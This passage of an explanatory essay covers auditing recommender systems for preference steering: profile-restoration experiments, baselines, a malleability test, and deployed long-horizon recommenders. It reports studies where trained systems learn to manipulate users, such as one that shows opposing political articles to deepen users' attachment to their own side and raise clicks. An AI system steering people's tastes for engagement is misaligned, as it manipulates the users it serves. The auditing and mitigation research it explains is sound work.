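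This method isolates changes in users only if both groups see the same things when they are treated identically. With a personalised recommender, identical treatment means only that the same policy applies to both groups. When the boost on the invented service ends, the boosted users' profiles still contain two weeks of extra true crime, so their home screens still differ from the other group's. The comparison with a fresh group each day has the same problem, because the two groups' profiles reflect different histories. The earlier carry-over estimate of 0.25 therefore mixes persistence in users with persistence in profiles. The same may be true of the Douyin experiment, in which people's accounts collected no new data while they watched as guests.

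### Restoring the profile

To separate the two, an auditor with the service's cooperation can randomise the profile as well as the boost. The procedure has four steps:

1. Save a copy of every participant's profile before the boost.
2. Promote true crime to a random half of the participants for two weeks.
3. When the boost ends, choose a random half of each group, restore their profiles to the saved copies and freeze them. Everyone else's profile continues to update as usual.
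4. Apply the same policy to everyone, and compare the four groups' viewing four weeks later.

The results on the invented service might look like this, as the share of evenings on which people watch true crime:

| | Profile kept | Profile restored |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted earlier | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Never boosted | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| Difference | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |

The carry-over falls from 1.5 points to 0.6 when the service restores the profile, so 0.9 points depended on the profile. As a fraction of the 6 extra points that people watched during the boost, the carry-over falls from 0.25 to 0.10. An auditor who treated the whole 0.25 as habit would have overestimated habit by a factor of at least 2.5.

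Restoring the profiles of users who never had the boost affects the result, because the saved copies are six weeks out of date by the end of the test. Outdated profiles make recommendations slightly worse, which here lowers true-crime viewing by 0.2 points even without a boost. If the auditor had compared the restored boosted users with a comparison group whose profiles had not been restored, the carry-over would have looked like 0.4 points instead of 0.6.

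The remaining 0.6 points could come from something other than habit. Restoring the profile doesn't cancel subscriptions or make people forget what they discovered about their own taste, so the auditor would still have to check for both. The service must also restore everything else that depends on viewing history, such as rows of half-finished series, emails and notifications, or some of the recommender's contribution will look like a change in the user.

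Restoring individual profiles also does not erase what the recommender has learned about titles from everybody's viewing. If boosted users make a series look popular, the recommender may start showing it to users who never had the boost. Luo and colleagues point out that such spillovers would make their estimates too low, because the comparison group would receive part of the effect. The problem shrinks if only a small share of the service's users take part.

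The test needs far more users than measuring the simple boost did, because it compares two differences, each with its own random error. If viewing varies between users as much as in the earlier example, 10,000 users in each of the four groups would give a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 1.7 points for the part that depends on the profile. With 100,000 in each group, the interval would be about 0.65 to 1.15 points.

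Even a precise 0.9 would not be evidence of steering, since a recommender that only tries to match users' tastes could produce it too.

### How habit and profile reinforce each other

The user's habit and the recommender's profile help to sustain each other, so the 0.6 points are not simply the user's share of the persistence, nor the 0.9 the recommender's. When the service keeps the profile, boosted users go on seeing more true crime after the boost ends. Watching some of it adds to their habit stock and keeps the profile tilted towards true crime. Restoring the profile on the day the boost ends breaks this loop, so some of the habit that would otherwise have lasted fades.

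The service can measure how much this matters by changing the timing of the reset. Suppose it lets some boosted users keep their profiles for the whole four weeks and restores them only on the day of measurement. It does the same for some users who never had the boost, and the difference between the two groups is 1.0 point. The boosted users' own behaviour has changed by 1.0 point, but only 0.6 points of that would have lasted without the profile's influence. The other 0.4 points are also a real change in the users, but the recommender sustained it. The remaining 0.5 of the original 1.5 points come from what is on the home screen that day.

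The profile's effect also depends on whose profile it is. In the Netflix choice model, the same recommendation adds more viewing among people who already like a title, so a profile tilted towards true crime will add more among users whose taste for it has grown. To measure the profile's effect alone, the service could give the profiles of boosted users to similar users who never had the boost. If this raised their viewing by 0.7 points, the profile alone would account for 0.7 of the 1.5 points and the change in users alone for 0.6. The remaining 0.2 would appear only when both are present, and no experiment can assign it to one or the other.

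## Comparing taste change under the deployed system and under alternatives

Restoring users' profiles shows how much of a lasting change depends on what the recommender has stored about them. It can't show whether users would have changed just as much if the service had chosen items in some other way. Tastes move whatever people watch, so the auditor has to compare the change under the deployed policy with the change under a baseline policy. The difference is the excess shift:

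excess shift = taste change under the deployed policy − taste change under the baseline policy

Suppose the invented video service randomly assigns users to three kinds of home screen for six months. Each group starts by watching true crime on 10% of evenings. Under the deployed policy, which maximises engagement over several months, that share rises by 8 points. Under a short-horizon version of the same recommender, which maximises only the immediate response, it rises by 6 points. Under an editorial feed, which staff put together and which is the same for everyone, it rises by 2 points. The deployed policy's excess shift is therefore 2 points relative to the short-horizon version and 6 points relative to the editorial feed. Because the figure depends on the baseline, an excess shift is hard to interpret unless the auditor names the baseline used.

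These figures measure viewing, which depends on what the screen shows as well as on taste. When preferences are hidden, *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing what people choose in a fixed situation. At the end of the six months, the invented service could show all three groups the same home screen for a week. If the groups then chose alike, the policies would have changed what users watched without changing what they wanted.

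### Random recommendation as the baseline

An experiment like this exposes real users to every policy. Carroll and colleagues, whose paper set the pattern for such comparisons, aim to estimate the shifts before a service deploys a policy. They first train a model of how preferences change. A neural network takes the screens a user has seen and the choices the user made, and estimates the user's current taste. A choice rule, which the researchers assume they know, combines that estimate with the next screen to predict the next choice. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match what users chose, so the researchers don't have to observe tastes directly.

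To forecast the effect of a new policy, the researchers let the policy pick a screen, draw a simulated choice from the model, add both to the user's history and repeat. They average many such runs to see how tastes would probably change.

The ideal baseline, in their view, would be the tastes people would develop if they could see and weigh everything in the catalogue. Nobody can do that, so they use random recommendations instead and call the result "natural preference shifts". They also use a cruder baseline, the user's initial tastes, which treats any change at all as suspect. Their measure of distance from a baseline is:

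D = Σ E[x(t)·u(t) − x(t)·n(t)]

x(t) is the item the user picks at step t under the policy being tested, u(t) is the user's taste at that step, and n(t) is the taste the same user would have had under the baseline. Multiplying an item by a taste gives the item's value to someone with that taste. E is the average over simulated runs, and the sum covers every step. If a user has come to value an evening of true crime at 8, but would have valued it at 3 after months of random recommendations, that evening adds 5 to the distance.

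Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle, all starting near 130 degrees. They made users' choices more predictable around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their tastes there. The table shows the total value of the items users picked, judged first by their tastes at the time and then by the two baselines. The penalised policies learned to maximise the sum of all three columns instead of engagement alone.

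| Policy | Current tastes (engagement) | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon policy had the highest engagement, but the items that produced it would have been worth nothing, on average, to the same people at the start. Subtracting the last column from the first gives the distance from the natural shifts, which is 8.58 for the long-horizon policy and 3.70 for the short-horizon one. The penalty cut the long-horizon figure to 0.71. It also cut engagement by about 30%, to below that of the ordinary short-horizon policy, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The penalised policy's high scores in the other two columns are less impressive than they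 look, because it learned to maximise them.

Unlike an ordinary distance, this measure can be negative. When the comparison is with users' initial tastes, the penalised long-horizon policy has a distance of −0.93, because its items suited those tastes better than users' current ones. An auditor who used this measure alone could miss a change in taste that made the recommended items less appealing.

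All the figures above use the simulated users' true tastes, which no auditor will have. When Carroll and colleagues scored the same policies with the learned model, the penalised long-horizon policy still scored better than the unpenalised one. But the unpenalised policy's estimated distance from the natural shifts was 3.53 instead of the true 8.58, which made it slightly less than the short-horizon policy's true distance. An error that large is a serious problem for anyone trying to estimate an excess shift, even though the ranking was correct.

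Carroll and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They built the setting so that steering would benefit the recommender, so the results show that the method can detect steering, but not how often real services do it. Real tastes probably change in more complicated ways, for instance through beliefs about the world. The method also depends on the assumed choice rule, since an auditor using a wrong rule can mistake the effect of what is on screen for a taste. When the researchers tried one wrong rule, the estimates were still fairly accurate. They also found that a worse rule predicted choices less accurately, which an auditor could check with real records.

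### Other baselines, and tests on real users

Random recommendation is hard to call "natural" because random draws reproduce the mix of titles in the catalogue. If a third of the invented service's titles were true crime, a random feed would show most users far more of it than they had ever watched. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, tastes also drifted under random recommendation, but in the opposite direction from where the engagement-seeking policies pushed them.

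*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind on real users. The experiment replaced the personalised feed of about 2 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India from February to December 2023, while about 6 million others kept theirs. The analysis covers 231,814 active Hindi-language users and focuses on "toxic" posts, meaning rude or abusive ones, many of them aimed at Muslims. Over a month, treated users saw 27% fewer toxic posts and shared 20% fewer, but they were 18% more likely to share a toxic post they saw. Treated users who had previously seen very little toxic content saw more of it, about 13 posts a month instead of 10, but did not share more. In a later survey of over 8,000 users, political attitudes were the same in both groups, and the survey was large enough to rule out a difference of 5 percentage points.

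Kalra concludes that online behaviour mostly reflects existing tastes and hardly responds to the feed. This is good evidence that a different feed does not quickly change what people share. But the users in the experiment had already spent time on the personalised feed, and a taste shaped by that feed would appear just as resistant to change as one they had brought with them. Kalra's theoretical model doesn't help distinguish the two, because it assumes that preferences are fixed.

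The platform gave each treated user a randomly drawn profile close to the average one, so people saw roughly what the average user sees rather than random content. Treated users also spent 35% less time on the platform, so the groups differed in how much they saw as well as what they saw.

The next baseline, popularity, gives everyone the titles that most people watch, which is close to an average feed. Comparing the deployed system with it measures what personalisation adds. However, the deployed recommender partly determines what is popular on a service. After a year of heavy promotion, the invented service's most popular titles would include a lot of true crime, so the baseline would contain the effect that the auditor is trying to measure. A popularity baseline also pulls people towards hits, so a recommender compared with it can seem to be pushing people into niches when it has only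 stopped pushing them towards hits. In an experiment on a news site, *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) found that personalised recommendations cut the average popularity of the recommended articles by 49% in daily figures, and that readers who received them explored a wider range of articles than the control group.

Studies of social networks usually use a chronological feed as the baseline for measuring the effect of ranking posts by predicted engagement. In an eight-week experiment around the 2024 American presidential election, described by Northwestern University (2026), William Brady's team randomly assigned 2,000 active users of the social network Bluesky, all self-identified Democrats or Republicans, to one of three feeds. One imitated the engagement-based ranking of large platforms, one was chronological, and one made the content more diverse. According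 to the university, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content and left people worse at judging what others consider normal. The team wrote all three algorithms, so it knew exactly how they differed. However, it tested only an imitation of the platforms' ranking, and the findings concern what people saw and believed about others more than what they wanted to see.

A chronological feed is only as neutral as the list of accounts a user follows. On X, the algorithm had already influenced that list, because people kept following accounts it had shown them. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this could also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no effect on political attitudes from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. An auditor can avoid part of the problem by assigning new users to the baseline before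 they have followed anyone. On a video service, "newest first" would depend on the release schedule, so a month with several true-crime premieres would look like a month of promoting true crime.

An editorial feed is a practical baseline because a service could run one. However, the comparison measures only how the recommender differs from a particular group of editors. Those editors may favor crime stories or avoid them, and they may fill the front page with them during a famous trial. The same recommender would therefore have a different excess shift at another company whose editors chose differently.

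Companies often compare their current recommender with an older version. In the Netflix experiment that froze the recommender for some subscribers, Aridor and colleagues found that 60 days of updates raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%. Plays moved away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly towards titles of middling popularity. This comparison is precise and realistic, but it covers only two months of engineering, and any effect on taste that both versions share cancels out. The experiment also measured plays while the two versions were running, so it can't show whether anyone's taste changed.

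The most useful baseline for an auditor who suspects steering is a short-horizon version of the deployed system, because comparing the two can isolate the effect of optimising over months. Both versions must have the same catalogue, training records and amount of exploration, or the comparison will also reflect those differences. Taste changes that both versions cause as a by-product cancel out in the comparison, however large.

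No baseline suits every purpose. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the right one depends on people's culture and stage of development, but still proposes a limit on how far a system may move someone's preferences from the baseline, both in a single step and in total. If a regulator adopted such a limit, most of the argument would be about which baseline to use.

### Large shifts that nobody aimed for

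A big excess shift is tempting evidence of steering, but recommenders can produce one without any tendency to seek it. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, study a recommender that only tries to predict what a user will like. It gives each item a score s, which is positive if the user will probably like it, and shows high-scoring items more often. Users differ from its predictions in one respect: exposure slightly strengthens the opinion they seem to hold already. For a positive score, the true chance that the user likes the item is:

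true chance = predicted chance + γ × (1 − predicted chance) × r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

γ measures how impressionable the user is. With γ = 0.2 and a score of 0.5, the recommender predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the true chance is 69%. The recommender then raises its estimate, which raises the user's chance of a like again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the catalogue, the estimated preferences grow stronger at every step without converging, unless every score starts at zero.

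The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the growth continues but soon becomes tiny. At a score of 2, the predicted chance is 88% and the drift adds only 0.2 points. Taste in this model also responds directly to the recommender's score, the shortcut that Curmei and colleagues objected to. The paper also reports a large experiment at Facebook, in which showing people fewer potentially objectionable videos raised engagement by up to 2%, but the experiment didn't test whether tastes had been drifting.

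A second mechanism, biased assimilation, moves people towards content they already like and away from content they dislike. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, write it as:

p(t+1) ∝ p(t) + η(p(t)·q)q

In this model, p is the user's taste, q is the recommended item, and η is the size of each step. The product p·q is the user's liking for the item, from −1 to 1, and the model rescales p to length 1 after every step. Suppose a user's liking for true crime is 0.5 and η is 0.1. After ten true-crime recommendations the liking is 0.83, and after twenty it is 0.97. A user who began with a mild dislike would come to dislike true crime more, just as steadily.

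In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a recommender can easily achieve near-perfect ratings by finding something the user likes a little and recommending it repeatedly. High satisfaction at the end of an audit period is therefore not evidence that the recommender matched the user's initial taste. Dean and Morgenstern also show how to choose a mixture of items that leaves tastes roughly unchanged, if the catalogue is varied enough.

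Biased assimilation is also a problem for random baselines. Dean and Morgenstern cite earlier work by Hązła and colleagues in which a population splits into two opposed groups even though everyone sees the same randomly chosen content. If people behave like this, a deployed policy could change tastes a lot, but no more than a random policy would.

*Algorithmic Drift* (Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues, 2024) compares simulated users who receive recommendations with an "organic" version without a recommender, in which users choose for themselves from imperfect knowledge of the items. The users who receive recommendations can ignore them and search the whole catalogue, or look at the list and still follow their own preferences. These details affect the comparison because a recommender has less opportunity to change the tastes of users who often ignore it.

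*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly why a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. It simulates two years of shopping and music listening with eight kinds of recommender, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm records. Each person's consumption became steadily less diverse no matter how often people followed the recommendations, even if they never did. On Last.fm, people who relied more on recommendations ended up with more varied listening. An auditor who saw only the two years with a recommender would probably have blamed it for the narrowing.

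The simulation doesn't prove that people narrow their choices on their own, though, because much of the repetition comes from its rule for how users choose without a recommender. Under that rule, 40% of the items they consider are ones they have consumed most often before, and another 40% are general favourites. A no-recommender baseline always depends on an assumption about how people would otherwise find things.

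### Users who notice and cut back

All these models treat users as fairly passive. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) instead models people who notice that their opinions are drifting and click less. After a click, a user's opinion becomes a weighted average of the original opinion, the current one and the recommended item. Without a click, it moves back towards the original, though friends also influence it. Whenever the opinion is too far from the original, the user's chance of clicking falls by a fixed factor.

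Suppose a user with no friends starts with an opinion of 0, sees only items at 1, and forms each new opinion by weighting the original opinion by 0.5, the current one by 0.3 and the item by 0.2. If the user always clicks, their opinion settles at about 0.29. If they tolerate a drift of only 0.15, every click takes them past that limit and they halve their chance of clicking each time, so the chance tends towards zero and their opinion returns to 0. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove a general version of this result for cases where the recommendations and the friends' opinions are both far enough from the user's own. Cutting back is worthwhile for people who value keeping their opinions more than the enjoyment they give up. In the model the chance of clicking never recovers, which seems too strict, because some people delete an app and later reinstall it.

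Users who cancel can bias an audit. Suppose that 5% of the deployed group on the invented service had increased their true-crime viewing by 30 points, disliked the change and cancelled. The average rise among those who stayed would be 6.8 points instead of 8, and the excess shift over the short-horizon version would fall from 2 points to 0.8. A policy could look milder because it had driven away the people it affected most. Baselines lose people too. In the Indian experiment, users who had seen the most toxic content cut their viewing the most when personalisation stopped. The auditor should keep everyone in the group they were first assigned to and invite those who left to take part in the final test week.

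### What the 8, 6 and 2 points mean

If nobody has left and the groups still differ by the same amounts when they see the same home screen, the 2-point difference between the deployed policy and its short-horizon version is the longer horizon's effect on taste. If users vary as much as in the earlier examples, the 95% interval would be about 1.4 to 2.6 points with 10,000 users in each group, and about 0.2 to 3.8 with 1,000. Habit has probably magnified the difference. At the habit strength used before, extra exposure worth about 1.3 points would grow to 2 points over six months.

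Long-horizon training can reward steering, but the 2 points don't prove that steering took place. A policy trained to increase next month's viewing may favour long series because people come back to finish them, and a lot of true crime comes in long series. It may also recommend more unfamiliar genres, because what it learns will be useful later, and so help some people discover a liking they already had.

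The 4-point difference between the short-horizon version and the editorial feed is the combined effect of personalising the screen and replacing these particular editors. It could include better matching, discovery and taste change as a by-product. It does not rule out steering by the short-horizon version, because if the company had tried several such versions and kept the one with the best renewal figures, it would still have been selecting for long-run effects.

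Viewing also rose by 2 points under the editorial feed, so a rise of that size can happen without a personalised recommender. A hit podcast, ordinary habit or the editors' choices could have caused it.

Averages can also hide differences between users. An excess shift of 2 points might mean that everyone moved a little, or that a tenth of users moved by 20 points and the rest not at all. A shift of zero would not rule out steering either, because the deployed policy could have moved some users towards true crime and others away from it by the same amount.

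## Testing whether a system steers tastes on purpose

The deployed policy and its short-horizon version differ by 2 points on the invented video service. To find out whether steering caused this gap, an auditor first has to know when a recommender would gain from changing what people like.

### A two-day example

Suppose a recommender chooses one item to show a user today, and engineers measure its success by the user's engagement. Item A produces engagement of 1.0 today and leaves tomorrow's at 1.0. Item B produces only 0.8 today but starts a habit that raises tomorrow's to 1.4. A short-horizon policy, which counts only today's engagement, picks A by 1.0 to 0.8. A policy that counts both days picks B by 2.2 to 2.0. If B started no habit, tomorrow's engagement would be 1.0 either way, and that policy would pick A by 2.0 to 1.8.

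Choosing B is steering because B suits the user's present taste less well than A, and the planner picks it only for its effect on the user's later taste. For the planner to pick B, the habit B forms must raise tomorrow's engagement by more than the 0.2 lost today. The planner must also give tomorrow's engagement enough weight. If it counts that engagement at less than half its value, it picks A even when B would produce the full lift of 0.4.

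Real systems differ in this weight. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, note that one system for news articles multiplied the value of each further step by 0.4, and one for product recommendations by 0.9. In the two-day example, the first system would pick A and the second would pick B. If the habit never faded and the service ran for years, the first system would also pick B.

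### The malleability test

The example suggests testing a system by holding users' present tastes fixed, varying how easily those tastes change, and checking whether the recommendations change. The short-horizon policy picks A however strong the habit is, while the two-day planner switches from A to B once the lift passes 0.2.

An auditor can't control how malleable real people's tastes are, so the test needs simulated users. Estimates of habit formation indicate how strongly these users' tastes should respond to what they watch. The auditor trains the recommender once on users who respond that strongly and once on users whose tastes don't respond at all, then compares what the two versions show to users with the same current tastes. The tastes must match because a recommender that merely follows its users also shows more true crime once they have come to like it.

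A weaker version of the test works with real users. The auditor can check whether people who form habits easily are shown more true crime than people who have the same present taste but form habits less easily. But the two groups may differ in other ways that affect what the recommender shows them, such as how long they have used the service.

The malleability test has a basis in a causal theory of agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Its example is a mouse on ice that usually finds cheese on its right. If researchers moved the cheese to the left, the mouse would learn to go left, given time. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change if the pipe became wider. Kenton and colleagues propose using this kind of adaptation to tell goal-directed influence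 from incidental influence. The malleability test applies this idea to influence on users' tastes.

Their theory also explains why the auditor has to retrain the recommender. If someone rewires a heater to cool the room, the thermostat doesn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, a trained policy that no longer learns keeps making the same choices whatever their effects, and it is the training process and the people who run it that adapt.

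Kenton and colleagues also describe how to tell whether a system optimizes for something for its own sake or only as a means. An auditor could simulate users who come to like true crime more without becoming more engaged. A recommender that had promoted the genre to raise engagement would stop promoting it, while one that managers had set to make the genre popular would continue.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the theory depends on separating ordinary variables from the "mechanisms" that govern them, without defining a mechanism. Researchers can draw the same causal model with or without mechanisms, and the method finds an agent in only one of the drawings. This matters less in an audit, where the mechanism to vary is clearly how strongly exposure or consumption changes taste. The paper also objects that the method is theoretical rather than practical, which is harder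 to answer. The method's proof assumes that the system finds the best policy in every altered world, but real training often doesn't. If the recommendations stay the same, training may have missed a better policy that steers tastes, so a negative result is less informative than a positive one.

### Exploration that looks like steering

A recommender can also give up engagement today to learn about the user. Suppose a third item, C, earns 2.0 a day from each of the 40% of users who like it and nothing from the rest, and the recommender can't yet tell the two groups apart. Showing C to everyone today earns an average of 0.8 per user. Tomorrow the recommender shows C to those who liked it and A to everyone else, which earns an average of 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.4. These figures are the same as item B's, although no user's taste has changed.

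The malleability test can separate the two cases. When tastes cannot change, C is still worth 2.2 to the planner, but B falls to 1.8. The auditor can also stop the recommender from learning from today's response. B then keeps its advantage, but C loses it because the recommender can no longer use that response to choose who sees C tomorrow.

There is a complication, though. When tastes change easily, profiles go out of date sooner and exploration becomes more valuable, so a recommender may explore more without steering anyone. The auditor therefore needs a third group of simulated users, whose tastes change just as much but at random, regardless of what they watch. On the invented service, true crime's share of the home screen might look like this for simulated users with the same present tastes and profiles:

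| Simulated users' tastes | Short-horizon version | Deployed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Never change | 12% | 13% |
| Change at random | 12% | 14% |
| Change in response to viewing | 12% | 19% |

When viewing changes tastes, the deployed policy shows 7 points more true crime than the short-horizon version. One of those points remains even when tastes never change, so it has some other cause, such as exploration or the appeal of long series. Random changes in taste add another point. The remaining 5 points appear only when viewing affects taste, and they are the evidence of steering. The auditor should train each version several times, because training can produce different policies by chance. If repeated runs differ by about a point, 5 points is a clear result.

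The direction of the response matters because a recommender built to protect users' tastes, like the penalised policies Carroll and colleagues simulated, may also change its choices when tastes become easier to move.

Records from real users offer a further check. In Luo and colleagues' account of the bedtime campaign, a temporary change in the feed gives the recommender the most information about users whose profiles were most wrong. Exploration should therefore focus on uncertain profiles and stop soon after a user ignores a genre. If the recommender keeps offering true crime to people who have ignored it for weeks, it is probably not doing so to learn about them.

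### Steering without a long horizon

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed that a short-horizon policy is not always safe, although the two-day example suggests it is. They distinguish an incentive that is present, meaning that some behaviour would improve performance, from one that training reveals, meaning that the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and experience. Engineers often hide an incentive by training a system only on immediate results, but other parts of the training process can reveal it again.

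The main example is population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In one test, each learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered a learner's score by half a point in the present round and raised it by a full point in the next. Without selection, learners trained only on the present round nearly always refused to cooperate, as intended. In large populations with selection, learners often cooperated, although each still learned only from the present round. Those that happened to cooperate were still gaining points from their earlier cooperation when selection took place, so they were more likely to survive.

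Even without selection, Q-learning, a common method, kept cooperating in three of five runs when it was set to ignore future rewards. It made random moves so rarely that cooperation usually followed cooperation, which made cooperating look more rewarding than it was. An auditor who uses a short-horizon version as a baseline should therefore run the malleability test on that version too.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever topic it showed them and came back more often if they liked it. Selecting learners for accuracy made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy.

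A company selects in a similar way when it tests several versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the best retention. If ten short-horizon versions differed by accident in how often they show item B, a one-day experiment would favour the versions that show it least, but a two-day experiment would favour those that show it most. After the two-day experiment, the company would launch a steering policy that nobody had designed. To detect this, the malleability test has to repeat the company's selection of versions as well as the training of each one.

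The simulation doesn't establish how strong this effect is in practice. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into their environment, and they selected among 20 learners every ten steps, while a company may compare a few versions over weeks. But large companies run many experiments and can detect very small gains. As a remedy, the researchers moved learners between separate groups of users so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news recommender.

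### Planning to change users, and removing the reward for it

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) study policies that do plan ahead. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise rewards, often over many steps. They compare the policy a system learns this way with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies would ever make different recommendations in the same situation, they say the system exploits user tampering. This is nearly the same as the malleability test, but taken literally, their version would also count differences that arise from chance in training.

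In one simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 political articles, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Users who saw articles from the opposing side became more attached to their own. The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side a user was on. It then showed mostly opposing articles for another quarter, and articles from the user's own side for the rest. A strongly left-wing user clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, so showing a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one lost about 0.3 clicks on average. But doing so could make the user more likely to click on every later left-wing article, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender didn't do this to centrists, whose preferences it could not change.

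The sequence is hard to explain as exploration, because the recommender kept showing opposing articles after it had learned which side the user was on. But Kasirzadeh and Evans built in the polarising effect that it exploited, and a session of 30 articles from three sources is far simpler than a real feed. Retraining with that effect switched off would have applied their own definition more directly. They also found that a crude policy, which recommended at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. They read this as a warning, because training settled on the harmful policy even though a safer one was available. The similar rewards also suggest that the gain from steering was small, and training might not have found it in a noisier setting.

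Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, tried to remove that gain. Their method calculates future rewards as if users' tastes had developed under a default policy, whatever the recommender shows. In the two-day example, the second day after item B would count as 1.0 instead of 1.4. B would then total 1.8, so the planner would pick A.

The paper illustrates the idea with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The quick path is worth 10 points and the long one 1, but a person is blocking the quick path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent trained with the new objective gains nothing from moving the person, so it takes the long path, though it will use the quick one if the person has already fallen in for some other reason. A recommender trained this way could likewise adapt to a change in a user's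 tastes without gaining from causing one.

In the news simulation from 2020, the objective slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift. Users still became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations shifted their interests somewhat. Such a recommender could pass the malleability test and still change tastes a great deal as a by-product. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method is safe only where unintended influence does little harm.

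Experiments also cannot generally measure the effect the method needs beyond a single step, so engineers have to rely on simulation or extra assumptions. The simplest version freezes a model of the user's tastes and rewards the recommender for the clicks that the model predicts. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who became interested in politics independently of the recommender would then get recommendations based on an outdated model. Kenton and colleagues raise the deeper problem that a model trained on past clicks may reflect how people react to recommendations. A change in those reactions would then change the model and therefore the policy, so the recommender could still be influencing users in a goal-directed way. A diagram of the system can look safe if it omits how engineers built the model.

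### What deployed recommenders optimise

All three papers relied on simulations. Since then, companies have published much more about what their recommenders optimise, and several of these systems reward later engagement. *SWIM* (August 2026) describes a seven-day experiment on the main feed of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. Engineers replaced the component that picks one list of videos from about 70 candidates. They judged the change by time spent in the app, which rose by 0.351%, and by a seven-day retention measure, which rose by 0.048%.

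A recommender system can raise retention without changing anyone's taste. *ConAlign* (2026) reports a test at Kuaishou that raised retention and also widened the range of interests users pursued. The paper's explanation is that biased training had suppressed interests users already had.

In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that predicts a lasting return to Pinterest, an image-sharing service. They studied people who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them then became active on at least three days a week for two weeks. Saving images and following chains of related ones predicted this change. Light browsing across many categories was associated with a lower chance of it, after the researchers adjusted for how much people had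 seen. The engineers created rewards based on such behaviour, which Pinterest now uses in its home feed, related images, search and notifications.

A model trained on rewards chosen because they predict return visits may itself predict only what happens within a session. The long-term aim comes from the people who chose the rewards, so an auditor who checks only whether the algorithm plans ahead would miss it. Wang and colleagues note that part of their evidence is observational, so users who browse more deeply may be people who were going to return anyway.

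*SaFRO* (2026) evaluates methods for Kuaishou's search function with a simulator that predicts whether a user will return the next day. Such a simulator gives a company part of what the malleability test needs, although it predicts visits rather than tastes. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month Pinterest experiment, with about 12 million users in each group, on a model that promoted images people were likely to save and return to. Clicks on revisited images rose by around 1%. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that optimising the long-run relationship between viewers and creators raised Kuaishou's weekly retention by 0.021%, which the paper calls highly significant at that scale.

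Short-horizon methods remain common. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes the usual industry practice as predicting whether a user will engage briefly with an item and showing whatever scores highest. YouTube's best-known reinforcement learning system falls between short- and long-horizon methods. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the system chose which videos entered the ranking process, not what appeared on the final page, and YouTube judged it by watch time. Maystre and colleagues describe another YouTube system that optimised engagement over a single viewing session.

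Spotify's podcast recommender is the clearest published case of a company optimising for habit. Maystre and colleagues designed it to foster "item-level listening habits", such as returning to a show whenever a new episode comes out. One model predicts whether a listener will try a podcast, and a second, the "stickiness" model, predicts how much they will listen over the following weeks, given their history with that show. The system combines the two because people often don't stick with the podcasts they are most likely to try. In one experiment, listening attributable to recommendations rose by 81% over 60 days among the users affected. The system now serves hundreds of millions of people.

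This recommender accounts for how listening today changes a person's later relationship with a show, so it would probably respond to the malleability test. That alone wouldn't prove steering, because a listener may keep returning to a show that the recommender helped them discover and that suits a taste they already had. To distinguish discovery from steering, an auditor would need simulated listeners who have fixed tastes but don't yet know which shows they like. Only the part of the response that disappears for these listeners would be evidence of steering.

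The Spotify paper also contains the best argument against assuming that every long-horizon recommender steers. One recommendation has a tiny effect on what someone does over two months, and Maystre and colleagues compare measuring it to measuring the effect of one unhealthy meal on lifelong health. In their illustrative experiments, building in the assumption that people form habits with particular shows reduced the data required by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a generic method. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, many systems may have an incentive to steer that training never reveals. Steering becomes easier to learn when engineers build in assumptions about how long-term effects arise, such as through habits with particular shows.

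### Research on leading users to chosen items

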